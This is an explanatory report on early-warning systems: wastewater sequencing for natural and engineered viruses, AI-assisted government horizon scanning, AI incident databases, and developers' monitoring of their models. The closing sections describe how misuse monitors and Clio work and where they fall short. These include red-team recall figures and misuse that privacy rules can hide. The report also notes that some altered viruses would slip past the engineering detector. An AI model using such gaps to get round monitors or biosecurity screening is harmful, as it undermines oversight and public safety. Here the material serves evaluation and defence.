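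Even "untargeted" systems can have software that limits what they detect. Researchers studying 78 weekly wastewater samples detected bird flu and a brief rise in hepatitis A without searching for either in particular. But a reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on unpublished papers, pointed out that the software first selected reads that resembled known families of human viruses. Even if the machine had sequenced a virus from an unknown family, the software would probably have discarded it before any later step of the analysis.

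### Flagging engineered viruses

Someone who wanted to cause a pandemic might start by modifying an existing virus. *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* (Nucleic Acid Observatory, 2024) describes a detector the Observatory built for such modifications. If someone inserts foreign material into a virus, some sequencing reads will span the join, so that only one end of the read matches the original virus.

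Sequencing machines also create false joins when two unrelated fragments stick together. The same false join rarely occurs twice at exactly the same place, so the software raises an alert only after it has detected a join at least twice. The Observatory tested several thresholds on 35 billion read pairs from wastewater, where each pair comes from reading a fragment from both ends.

| Times the same join must appear | Alerts | Engineered sequences among them |
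|---|---|---|
| Once | about 12,000 | 1 or more |
| Twice | 14 | 1 |
| Three times | 4 | 1 |

The engineered sequence was a harmless laboratory tool made from parts of HIV. Of the 13 false alarms at the middle setting, eight were accidental joins between gut viruses and bacteria, and five arose because the databases used to screen out harmless sequences were incomplete. Precision was only 7%, but a person can dismiss 13 false alarms quickly, so the cost rule would easily justify checking them. Requiring two sightings lowers the false alarm rate but roughly doubles the amount of sequencing needed, which means later detection or higher spending.

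The false alarm rate did not hold for other samples. The same software raised 64 alerts on 25 billion read pairs from a group in California. Many of these alerts came from a kind of sequencing error that the software did not yet exclude.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory also tested the software's recall on samples with known contents. In a simulation with 35 human viruses, the software flagged 71% of the reads it should have been able to catch. Researchers at the University of Missouri then added three engineered particles derived from HIV to real wastewater. The Observatory reported that the software flagged all three, catching an average of 85% of the reads that spanned a join, and flagged nothing in an untreated control sample. In the hardest case, only 329 of the 668 million read pairs came from the added particle. Eight of those 329 spanned a join, and the software flagged seven.

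These results apply to large insertions. A virus altered at a few single genetic letters might leave no join, and a dangerous natural virus might not have one either. The Observatory has sensibly kept the code private, because someone who knew its details could design a virus to evade it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the code for such weaknesses.

A US government research programme called FELIX aimed for broader tools that could recognise engineering in many organisms. Berkeley Lab, which helped test them, reports targets of 90% recall and a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Those targets were ambitious because bacteria exchange genes naturally. Yet if one sample in 10,000 were engineered, fewer than 1% of the alerts from a tool that just met the targets would be correct.

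### How many people must be infected first: modelled estimates

Researchers use data on known viruses to estimate how soon sequencing would detect a new one, since they can't release a new virus to test this. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined wastewater data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people were infected at the time. From these, they estimated the share of sequencing reads that come from a virus when 1% of people catch it in a week. They then calculated how much sequencing a single site would need each week to collect 100 reads of a spreading virus before a given share of the population had been infected.

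The table shows the estimated yearly cost, using data from the three studies that sequenced RNA.

| Source of the data | Norovirus, by 1% infected | Norovirus, by 0.01% | SARS-CoV-2, by 1% | SARS-CoV-2, by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | $52,200 | $141,000 | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Northern California | $86,800 | $144,000 | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Ohio | $141,000 | $5.91 million | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

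Norovirus is cheaper to detect because it infects the gut and enters sewage in large amounts. The differences between rows are more troubling. Even after adjustment for local infection rates, SARS-CoV-2 was hundreds of times more abundant in one study than in another. Differences in sewers and laboratory methods may explain part of this. An agency therefore can't assume that a figure from one city will hold in another.

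Costs fall sharply if the laboratory first enriches the sample with probes that capture chosen viruses. With enrichment, finding SARS-CoV-2 by 0.01% would cost $287,000 a year on the southern Californian data and $69,100 on the northern. But the probes only reliably help with viruses on their list, so using them is partly a return to BioWatch's approach, and they may make an unexpected virus harder to find.

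Detecting an engineered virus takes more sequencing, because few of its reads span a point where two sequences were joined. The Nucleic Acid Observatory estimated that sequencing 25 billion read pairs a week would cost about $1.5 million a year. If an engineered virus entered sewage in the same amounts as SARS-CoV-2, the system would typically raise an alert after 0.2% of people in the monitored area had caught it, though in one simulation in ten at least 0.5% had. With 10 billion read pairs a week, the alert would typically come at 0.4%, for 60% of the cost.

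The comparison with SARS-CoV-2 may make sequencing look more sensitive than it would be for some other viruses. *Predicting Influenza Abundance in Wastewater* found that influenza contributes a smaller share of reads at the same infection rate, so a virus that behaved like influenza would spread further before detection. Grimm and colleagues also count a virus as detected once 100 of its reads are in the data, which assumes that the software can recognise them. That is reasonable for a known virus, but recognising the reads is the hardest part of detecting an unknown one.

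More sequencing would lower the 0.2% figure almost in proportion, to about 0.02% with ten times as much, according to the discussion section of *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses With Metagenomic Sequencing*. For a virus that doubles every three days, that would bring detection forward by only about ten days. An operator could gain as much by getting results ten days sooner after taking a sample.

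Choosing better samples may be cheaper than either. McLaren and colleagues compared pooled wastewater from aircraft at Boston's airport with the city's sewage and found that human viruses typically made up a 13 times larger share of the reads in the aircraft samples. They estimate that detecting SARS-CoV-2 when one person in 1,000 is infected would take about $75 of sequencing with aircraft wastewater, compared with $1,000 with sewage. The data cover four days at one airport. Aircraft samples also contain waste from far fewer people, so they may miss an infection that is still rare. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* estimates that pooling nasal swabs from people in public places would be 10 to 100 times as sensitive as wastewater for a virus like SARS-CoV-2. This estimate also comes from a model, and the method depends on strangers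 agreeing to be swabbed.

### What sequencing has found in the field

The Observatory is now called SecureBio Detection, after the non-profit that runs it, and works with universities in the CASPER network. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people, with about a billion read pairs from each sample. Counts of SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus followed the trends in PCR tests and in clinics. This shows that the method can track common viruses, but it doesn't show how soon the method would find a rare one.

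Wastewater sequencing has detected a single case of measles near Chicago. *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing* (Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 measles reads among more than 900 million from a treatment plant that serves over a million people. The reads matched the virus from an unvaccinated child who had fallen ill two days before the plant took the sample. The health department knew of no other cases in the region.

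One person in a million is 2,000 times fewer than the 0.2% in the Observatory's estimate for engineered viruses. The two figures are compatible because any measles read is enough for a detection, whereas the engineering detector needs repeated reads across a join. Measles may also enter sewage in different amounts from SARS-CoV-2. With just one patient, detection also depends on luck, and a PCR test found no measles in the plant's sample from a week later.

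The detection came too late to serve as an early warning. The plant took the sample on 14 September 2025 and the researchers received the data on 3 October, 19 days later, when health officials were already dealing with the case. SecureBio (2026) reported in March that the network had since detected measles 21 times and had once notified a health department within seven days of sampling. For a virus that doubles every three days, saving those 12 days helps more than a tenfold increase in sequencing. SecureBio thinks the delay could soon fall to five days, and eventually to three.

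Those 21 detections provide little information about recall. As SecureBio acknowledges, measuring recall would require counting how often the network missed measles in a monitored area. American doctors must report measles, so health departments could supply a list of cases that doesn't depend on the sequencing, though it would leave out undiagnosed patients.

Targeted testing has a longer record. *Measles RNA detection in wastewater solids* (2026) reports positive results in 63 of 11,598 samples from 147 American treatment plants over six months. The odds of a measles case being diagnosed within seven days were about 15 times as high when a sample was positive. A positive result is therefore informative, but the tests could still have missed most cases. In one New Mexico county, wastewater tested positive 12 days before the first cases among residents, according to CIDRAP's *Look to the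 sewers* (2026). In another county, no cases followed a positive test. An infected traveller may have passed through, or local doctors may have missed a patient, so it's unclear whether to count the second result as a false alarm.

Sequencing can settle some of the arguments that BioWatch could not. In November 2025 the CASPER network found mumps downstream of an international airport. A PCR test might have shown only that mumps was present, but the sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain that the United States doesn't use. SecureBio concluded that the virus probably came from someone vaccinated abroad shortly before flying in, and there was no outbreak to investigate.

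Someone has to make such judgments for every flagged read, and by 2026 SecureBio's reviewers risked being overwhelmed by the number of flags. SecureBio now gives flagged reads first to leading AI models, along with criteria for judging them and a tool for searching genetic databases. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. SecureBio hasn't published how often the models dismiss a flag that an expert would have kept.

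## Horizon scanning in government

Most of the systems described so far look for something that has already started, such as an outbreak or an attack. Government horizon scanners look for developments that may not matter for another five or 20 years, so it can take a long time to learn whether a signal deserved attention.

### What happens to a signal

The European Union's institutions scan jointly through the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS). According to ESPAS's *Horizon Scanning*, the process assesses and ranks early signals, either for a decision or for further study. The project also publishes a deck of "signal cards" and updates it every year. The deck had 113 cards at the European Commission's last count.

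Suppose that in 2009 a foresight unit had come across a paper on growing meat from animal cells. An analyst would have summarised it and judged how much the idea could matter. Officials from the agriculture ministry might then have discussed it at a workshop and written scenarios (short accounts of possible futures), including one where most people stop buying beef. They could have tested a planned farm subsidy against each scenario, which practitioners call wind-tunnelling. This might have improved the subsidy without anyone issuing a warning.

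Software can do the scanning on its own, as Cuhls notes, but foresight practitioners now use AI for some of the later work too.

### What practitioners say about AI

The broadest evidence comes from the World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). In mid-2025 they surveyed 167 foresight practitioners from 55 countries, whom they found through their own foresight networks and the Dubai Future Foundation's. About two thirds already used AI in their work. Of these, 69% used it for analysing or grouping trends, 63% for developing scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning.

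Most users applied AI to simple research tasks such as summarising documents, and the survey report puts the gain in speed for these tasks at about 10–15%. That would save two or three days on a scan that takes 20 working days. Saving time was still the benefit users mentioned most often (39%), ahead of processing large amounts of data (17%).

The most common complaint, from 30%, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12% said they had to spend time checking because the sources and reasoning were hidden. Some worried about a bias towards English-language and Western material. Respondents also doubted that a system built on existing knowledge would pick out unlikely disruptions, which horizon scanners most want to find.

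Among private-sector respondents, 93% said they had the skills to use AI for foresight, compared with 53% in the public sector. Confidentiality rules can also keep public officials from giving internal documents to AI tools.

Self-reports like these are good evidence of which tools people use and what annoys them about the output, but weaker evidence of time saved, because people can misjudge their own speed. In a randomised trial published in July 2025 by the AI evaluation group METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. The trial tested early-2025 tools on a different kind of work, but foresight staff could be making the same mistake. Self-reports also can't show whether a unit now finds more risks, since respondents don't know what they missed.

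Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who had not. The World Economic Forum and OECD conclude from this that experience with AI makes people see it as more useful. But people who expected little from AI were probably less likely to try it, which could explain much of the gap.

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) reviews 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. It finds that practices vary widely and calls for robust standards, because early signals are hard to interpret. *Scan of scans*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, contributed to the review and synthesises 64 openly available technology scans. Most of these scans are too recent to check against events, but by 2035 they will be a valuable record, with dates, of what governments and others expected.

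### Dstl's pipeline

The most impressive reported gain comes from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which searches for new science that could matter to the armed forces. Its analysts used to read up to 800 articles a month, and about 1% gave them something they could act on. *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, a case study from the Analysis Function, the British civil service's network of analysts, describes the automated pipeline that Dstl built to improve on this.

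The pipeline collects papers and less traditional material from public sources online. Software sorts millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics. It then looks for papers with weak links to the rest of the literature, on the theory that a new idea will not yet have many connections. A further filter uses more than 200 key phrases and the date of publication. Finally, language models assess the documents against a list of criteria, using prompts that the team wrote.

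The search for weakly linked papers is a kind of anomaly detection, so it should do better than AIDOC's similarity ranking on unfamiliar technologies. But a paper can also have few links because it is poor or obscure, so the later steps have to remove a lot of rubbish. The key-phrase filter could remove good papers too. If the phrases are mostly names of technologies, it will tend to drop papers about things that have no name yet. Phrases such as "first demonstration" would be safer.

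The pipeline now sorts more than 300,000 articles a month, and analysts judge up to 40% of the articles they read to be useful, up from 1%. This "hit rate" measures precision. If the analysts still read 800 articles a month and reach the full 40%, they find 320 useful ones, but recall depends on how many useful articles there were in total.

| Useful articles among the 300,000 | Recall with 320 found |
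|---|---|
| 3,000 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 32% |
| 400 | 80% |

In all three cases the analysts would find about 40 times as many useful articles as before, so the pipeline has very probably also raised recall. But nobody can tell from the hit rate whether it finds most of what matters or a tenth of it. The newly found articles may also be more obvious on average than the earlier ones, and "up to 40%" is presumably the best result, not the typical one.

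Faculty, which built a related Dstl platform, reports in *Speeding up the process of finding emerging science and technology with AI* that the platform recommends articles based on analysts' past activity and has saved hundreds of hours. These recommendations may favour familiar subjects, since an analyst who has spent years on lasers will presumably be shown many articles about lasers.

### New terms and machine-written scenarios

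The Government Office for Science's *Automating Horizon Scanning using Artificial intelligence (AI)* describes another British project, a cross-government interest group on software that detects emerging terms in large collections of text. The software flags key phrases, and human scanners investigate them. The description includes no measured results.

New terms are easy to count as signals, but they can come into use too late or too early. Experts in a 1971 Japanese government survey expected a worldwide network for booking travel and hotels, long before "Internet" was a common word. Software that tracked only that word would have detected the idea many years late. In contrast, the Japanese surveys treat "cloned animal" as a widely used term by 1982, but the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, Dolly the sheep, was not announced until 1997.

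An Australian state government has tried language models at a later stage, for writing scenarios. Picavet, Maroni and colleagues report in *Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight* that the pilot showed potential to improve the scenarios, process data more efficiently and support decisions, but that human experts still had to validate the results. The project followed a design science approach, in which researchers build a tool, try it out and revise it. This is a sensible way to make a usable tool, but it can't show that the scenarios led to better decisions. That would require comparing them with scenarios from people working without AI.

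### Finland's 2,000 pages for AI readers

Finland has gone further than most countries in horizon scanning. Since 2012, its parliament's Committee for the Future has been developing a method called the Radical Technology Inquirer, which it uses to identify 100 emerging technologies and assess how each could change society over 20 years. EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies, reports in *Radical Technology Inquirer* that the committee started a pilot in 2024 that used generative AI to assess the effects of a single technology, humanoid robots. The resulting report, *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* by Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues (2025), is 272 pages long, partly because it documents the process in enough detail for others to judge its reliability.

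AI models improved so much during the pilot that the committee could also use them to search for technologies. The next full study used AI in most steps. *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting 100 technologies and their possible effects on 20 areas of life, from passenger transport to political power. It has a 90-page summary and more than 2,000 pages of appendices, which the team designed mainly for AI systems to read. Members of parliament are supposed to ask questions of a chatbot that has access to the material.

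This makes a huge study easier to use, but it adds another step where a risk can be missed. Björkroth and colleagues warn that the quality of answers differs between models, even with the same database and instructions. A warning on page 1,400 may reach a legislator who uses one model but not a colleague who uses another. Few people will have read enough of the study to notice the omission.

The committee has reviewed its own work at least once. Committee for the Future (2016) compared the state of technology with the committee's 2013 list and identified the entries that had advanced fastest. This was useful for updating the list, but the comparison covered only three years, and identifying the fastest-advancing entries can't show what the list had missed.

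### Past scans checked against what happened

A few scanning programmes have published scores for their predictions, and one included recall. The National Horizon Scanning Centre was the main British early warning system for new health technologies. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) compared the centre's predictions of which technologies would have a large impact with the opinions of experts three to five years later.

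Recall was 71%, precision 14% and the false alarm rate 27%. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 2.6, similar to that of the violence prediction tools Pollanen discussed. Simpson and colleagues considered this accuracy acceptable. It probably is for a health service that can monitor seven flagged technologies with few resources to catch one important one.

The recall figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%, which is consistent with the centre having predicted five of about seven important technologies. The study also scored the centre's predictions, so a technology the centre never examined would probably not have counted as a miss. The centre existed partly to help the health service control the spread of new technologies, so some of its false alarms may have been successful warnings.

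In 2009, conservation biologists named 15 little-known issues that could affect the world's wildlife. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) found that five of these, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had since had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. That is a good record for guesses about obscure subjects, although some of the people who made the list also graded it. The record also doesn't measure how many important issues the 2009 group left out.

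Japan has by far the largest record of government foresight. Every five years since 1971, the government has asked experts when they expect particular advances to happen. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reports that expert panels judged about 70% of the advances in the first five surveys to have happened at least in part.

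The realization rate of Delphi forecasts depends heavily on whether those realized "in part" are counted. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 未来工学研究所, 2011) reports the rate about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
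| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Only one in ten topics from the 1992 survey had fully come true. Later surveys included more basic science, which may be harder to forecast, so the low rate isn't clear evidence that the experts got worse. The panels ignored timing, because it was often hard to say in which year something had been achieved. A topic forecast for 1987 and achieved in 2005 counted as a success.

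The institute repeated the exercise for 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s. In its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), staff first looked for press releases and news articles showing that a topic had come true. They sent the doubtful cases to a network of experts and had specialists review the results. Again, about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part.

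Some of the forecasts failed. Experts in 1992 expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and quick development of large, error-free software by 2009. They also expected ISDN, a form of digital telephone line, to connect almost every country by 2004, but an alternative technology made it unnecessary. With each new survey, experts predicted a later date for preventing the spread of cancer within the body.

The most worrying error for early warning was instead to expect a breakthrough too late. Just before Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997, the experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo blames the method, which reports the median answer and encourages respondents to move towards it, so a few people who see a breakthrough coming barely affect the result. A majority vote among language models could have the same effect.

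The 70% is the share of listed topics that came true, so it is closer to precision than to recall. An advance that nobody listed can't lower it. To estimate recall, evaluators have to start from what happened and search the old surveys for it. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (岸本 and 富澤, 2025), of the Japanese government's foresight institute, have begun to do this for AI. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, they searched the surveys from 1971 onwards to trace how the surveys had treated AI and generative AI. Repeating the search for 50 major developments, chosen by people who had not read the surveys, would give an approximate recall figure for half a century of government foresight.

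### If the aim is to prepare

Many practitioners would object that anyone who scores their work this way misunderstands it. OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) defines strategic foresight as the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures" to inform decisions. A team that writes four incompatible scenarios knows that at least three will not happen. A scenario that does not happen may still be useful, for example if a plan for flights grounded by volcanic ash helps during a pandemic.

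This reply works well for scenarios but less well for scanning. A unit that lists a technology as an emerging issue is claiming that the technology may become important, and someone can check later whether it did. The reply would also excuse almost any failure unless someone measured preparation instead.

Preparation can be measured. Sutherland and colleagues checked whether 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of the 15 issues and more involved in them, and found that they had for most issues. The scan may have had little to do with this, since microplastics, for example, would have become well known anyway. Comparing the 15 issues with those the 2009 group considered but left off its list would help show whether the scan made a difference. A unit with more good signals than it has time to present could choose at random which ones to present to ministers, then check two years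 later whether those led to more plans or spending than the rest.

Scanners could also write their claims so that others can check them. In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, ranked 35 possible disruptions and estimated how soon each could happen. Near the top was a world in which people cannot tell what is true. Readers could disagree about whether this has already happened or ever will. Naming a survey question and a threshold would make the claim less striking but possible to score.

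Sentinel is a non-governmental team that watches for signs of global catastrophe. Language models filter millions of news items a week, and human forecasters assess the selected items and attach probabilities to many of their judgments. One weekly brief gave an 8% chance that Meta would achieve a particular goal, with individual estimates or bounds from 5% to 18%. Anyone could check a large set of such forecasts, because about eight of every 100 events given an 8% chance should happen. The team also reports an overall status, such as "green" when it sees no signs of an approaching catastrophe. This status is harder to score because it could stay green for years whether or not the team was good at spotting catastrophes. The probabilities also cover only the items that the language models select.

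Central banks have many more past crises to test against. In a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, Kellner, Lang and colleagues used language models to analyze financial news from 2005 to 2026 and rate the severity and likelihood of possible crisis triggers. Their indicator rose before major past events and correctly identified the source of the trouble. A foresight ministry could try the same method on its news archive. Leakage could inflate such results, since the models' training data probably includes accounts of the 2008 financial crisis.

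### Will every government see the same futures?

Half of the practitioners in the World Economic Forum and OECD survey relied on off-the-shelf AI tools. The most common were Microsoft's Copilot (22%) and ChatGPT (16%), and Copilot ran mostly on OpenAI's models at the time. If many governments ask similar models similar questions, they may get similar lists of emerging risks and overlook the same risks.

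Relying on the same AI system could make governments much more likely to all miss the same risk. Suppose ten governments each have a 50% chance of noticing a particular risk. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000, but if all ten in effect rely on the same system, the chance is one in two. This difference matters a great deal because governments warn each other, so one that notices a risk can alert the rest.

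Foresight units had reasons to agree before they had AI. They belong to the same international networks and read each other's reports, and the EU's signal cards are meant to be shared. Advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering stand out in the OECD's review of 129 exercises, but any competent unit would have listed them, so agreement on those subjects is no sign of a problem. It would be more useful to measure the share of topics that appear in only one country's scan, and to check whether it has fallen since units began using AI. The 64 public scans that Fraunhofer ISI collected would be a good place to start, because they run from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 2025.

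Using several models, as the World Economic Forum and OECD suggest for checking results, should help a little. Björkroth and colleagues found differences between models, so the choice of model matters, but models trained on much the same text tend to make correlated errors. Using different sources would probably help more. A Finnish unit that gives its model Finnish technical journals and interviews with local engineers will find things that a Canadian unit using the same model without those sources does not.

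Sharing software could make the problem worse. Dstl plans to share its code more widely, and other teams are adopting its approach. Most of them will get a much better scanner than they had, but those that also copy the 200 key phrases will all filter out the same articles.

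## Using AI to find risks from AI

Governments and companies now also use AI to watch for dangers from AI itself. Evidence of these dangers appears in the news, in developers' records of how people use their models, and in tests of the models. Scanning the news for AI incidents works much like scanning it for disease outbreaks and has similar weaknesses. Developers' records contain far more evidence, but outsiders can't read them. Tests can reveal a dangerous tendency before it hurts anyone, as long as the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

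### Incident databases

The most automated public record is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same occurrence into an "event" and tags each event by subject. AIM takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day, and GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into *incidents*, in which AI led to harm, and *hazards*, in which it plausibly could. GPT-4o then classifies each article in an event, and the event gets the most common label. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the entry and checks whether it belongs with any of the ten most similar entries already in AIM.

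An event without an AI tag never reaches the language models. If a welfare office cuts people's benefits because of a faulty algorithm, and local journalists write only about "the new computer system", AIM will probably miss it.

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, depends mainly on people. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions to the database, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they come across in their ordinary reading. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a new incident.

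In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. This rule is sensible for a database of harm, but it makes the database less useful for early warning, because a rise in faults that a system's own safeguards only just caught would mostly go unrecorded.

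The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. It doesn't collect incidents itself, so it has the same gaps as that database.

| Database | Who selects the cases | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Language models | About 17,600 incidents and hazards, mid-September 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Contributors and human editors | Incident numbers up to 1828, mid-November 2026 |
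| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Takes cases from the AI Incident Database | 1,600 incidents classified |

### What the counts measure

AIM's total is ten times larger partly because it includes hazards, which made up 37% of its entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them. Many hazards are statements about risk rather than events. Of 17 entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026 on OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, eight were hazards, and seven of those reported warnings, appeals or proposals by officials, experts or company leaders. The number of hazards therefore partly measures how much people talk about danger.

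Duplicates inflate the total too. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues point out that coverage of an incident can continue for months or years, as analyses and lawsuits follow the first reports. The grouping can fail even within four days. Two of the entries from 12 September appear to cover the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. The OECD's listing also fell from 17,629 entries to about 17,048 in about two days, presumably because the software had merged, removed or relabelled some.

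In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tried to clean up these records. They pooled AIM with the AI Incident Database and a third collection, AIAAIC, dropped AIM entries without actual harm, and used a language model to group reports of the same incident. They told the model to keep records separate when unsure, because losing an incident through a wrong merge is worse than leaving a duplicate. This left 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from AIM alone. Even after duplicates were removed, automated scanning had found many incidents that the human contributors had not.

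Human selection also introduces distortions. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new incidents between May and July 2026. At least 15, about a tenth, concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had searched the local press and worked backwards after seeing reports of manipulated election videos. The cluster suggests that a similar search in many other small countries would turn up incidents that nobody has recorded in English, not that Kosovo is unusually dangerous.

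Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as in scope. If each of these six steps let through 70% of cases in one country, 12% would reach the database. If each step let through 50% in another country, under 2% would, and the first country would appear to have more than seven times as many incidents for the same amount of harm.

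Rising counts have a similar problem, because they can reflect more dangerous AI, wider use of AI or more press coverage of it. According to AIM's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* therefore tracks each of 14 themes by its share of coverage rather than its raw count. This removes the effect of general growth in coverage, but a theme can still gain share just because it becomes fashionable.

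### Can language models sort the reports correctly?

The OECD's methodology page gives no recall or precision for AIM. Some of the closest published figures come from a similar system. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched hundreds of millions of news articles in several languages. Their software keeps articles that contain at least one of more than 100 AI-related keywords, and a language model then decides which of these report a specific event. On labelled articles, it identified event reports with 90% precision and 76% recall.

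A recall of 76% is good enough for a widely covered incident. If three articles cover it and the model's errors are independent, the model misses all three only about 1% of the time. But it has a 24% chance of missing an incident that appears in only one local newspaper. Zhang and colleagues also count an article as an event report only if it includes an identifiable actor, an AI system, a type of incident and a time or place. Slow, widespread harms, such as a gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI, seldom have all four.

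Assigning categories is a separate task. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The reviewers barely agreed with each other about severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed more closely than that with the labels the reviewers settled on after discussion, but this was a low standard to beat.

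Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement with each other on all five sets of categories, but the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents used for the test. They plan a larger study with incidents held back for testing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* tells users to treat the tracker's trends as indicative until a systematic validation is complete.

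In a newer study, Allmendinger and colleagues got more encouraging results with Claude Opus 5.5, a more recent model, which they used to label the risk, the victim and the companies involved. On 100 incidents, its agreement with one human coder was 0.92 on a similar scale. The test was small, but unreported harm is probably now a bigger weakness of these databases than errors in sorting the reports.

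### Records that only the developer can read

The gap between the number of incident records and the number of actual cases can be large, as it is for chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. They found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some of the 12 records summarised a whole pattern of behaviour instead of one case, so their software estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. One of these summary records was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

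OpenAI could make statements of this kind because it can analyse its own logs. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was more than a million people a week, an estimate that could not have come from scanning the news. The figure does not measure how many people the chatbot harmed, since it includes everyone who showed these signs, and many of them may have received good answers.

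Conversation logs are private and far too numerous for developers to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of the same name that Anthropic built to address this. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups the summaries by meaning. A model then writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into broader categories. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might see that several thousand conversations were about spreadsheet formulas without reading any of them.

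Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that Clio can describe what most people are doing. The test didn't measure what share of rare misuse Clio finds, and Clio's privacy rules make rare misuse harder to find. If ten people among a million users each ask for help with a different kind of attack, their conversations may end up in ten large groups about chemistry or programming, or in groups so small that the privacy rules hide them.

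Clio is better at finding misuse that follows a pattern. It helped Anthropic discover a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless alone. Clio needed no advance description of the network, which is the main advantage of anomaly detection. A few authorised staff can trace a suspicious group of conversations to the accounts behind it for enforcement. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's other detectors, which had flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons players.

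Anthropic later adapted the idea to models that operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) describes a system that summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. One click on an advertisement is harmless, but a summary covering thousands of clicks could reveal a click farm, which generates fake traffic for money.

Developers use monitors to check each conversation for dangers specified in advance. OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models (2025) describes a monitor for questions about biological weapons. Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to obtain dangerous information and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. The monitor caught all but four, a recall of 98.7%. That figure covers only the methods the testers thought of, and it doesn't measure how often the monitor flags harmless conversations, such as those with biology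 students. Because dangerous conversations are so rare, even a low false-alarm rate could mean that most flagged conversations are harmless.

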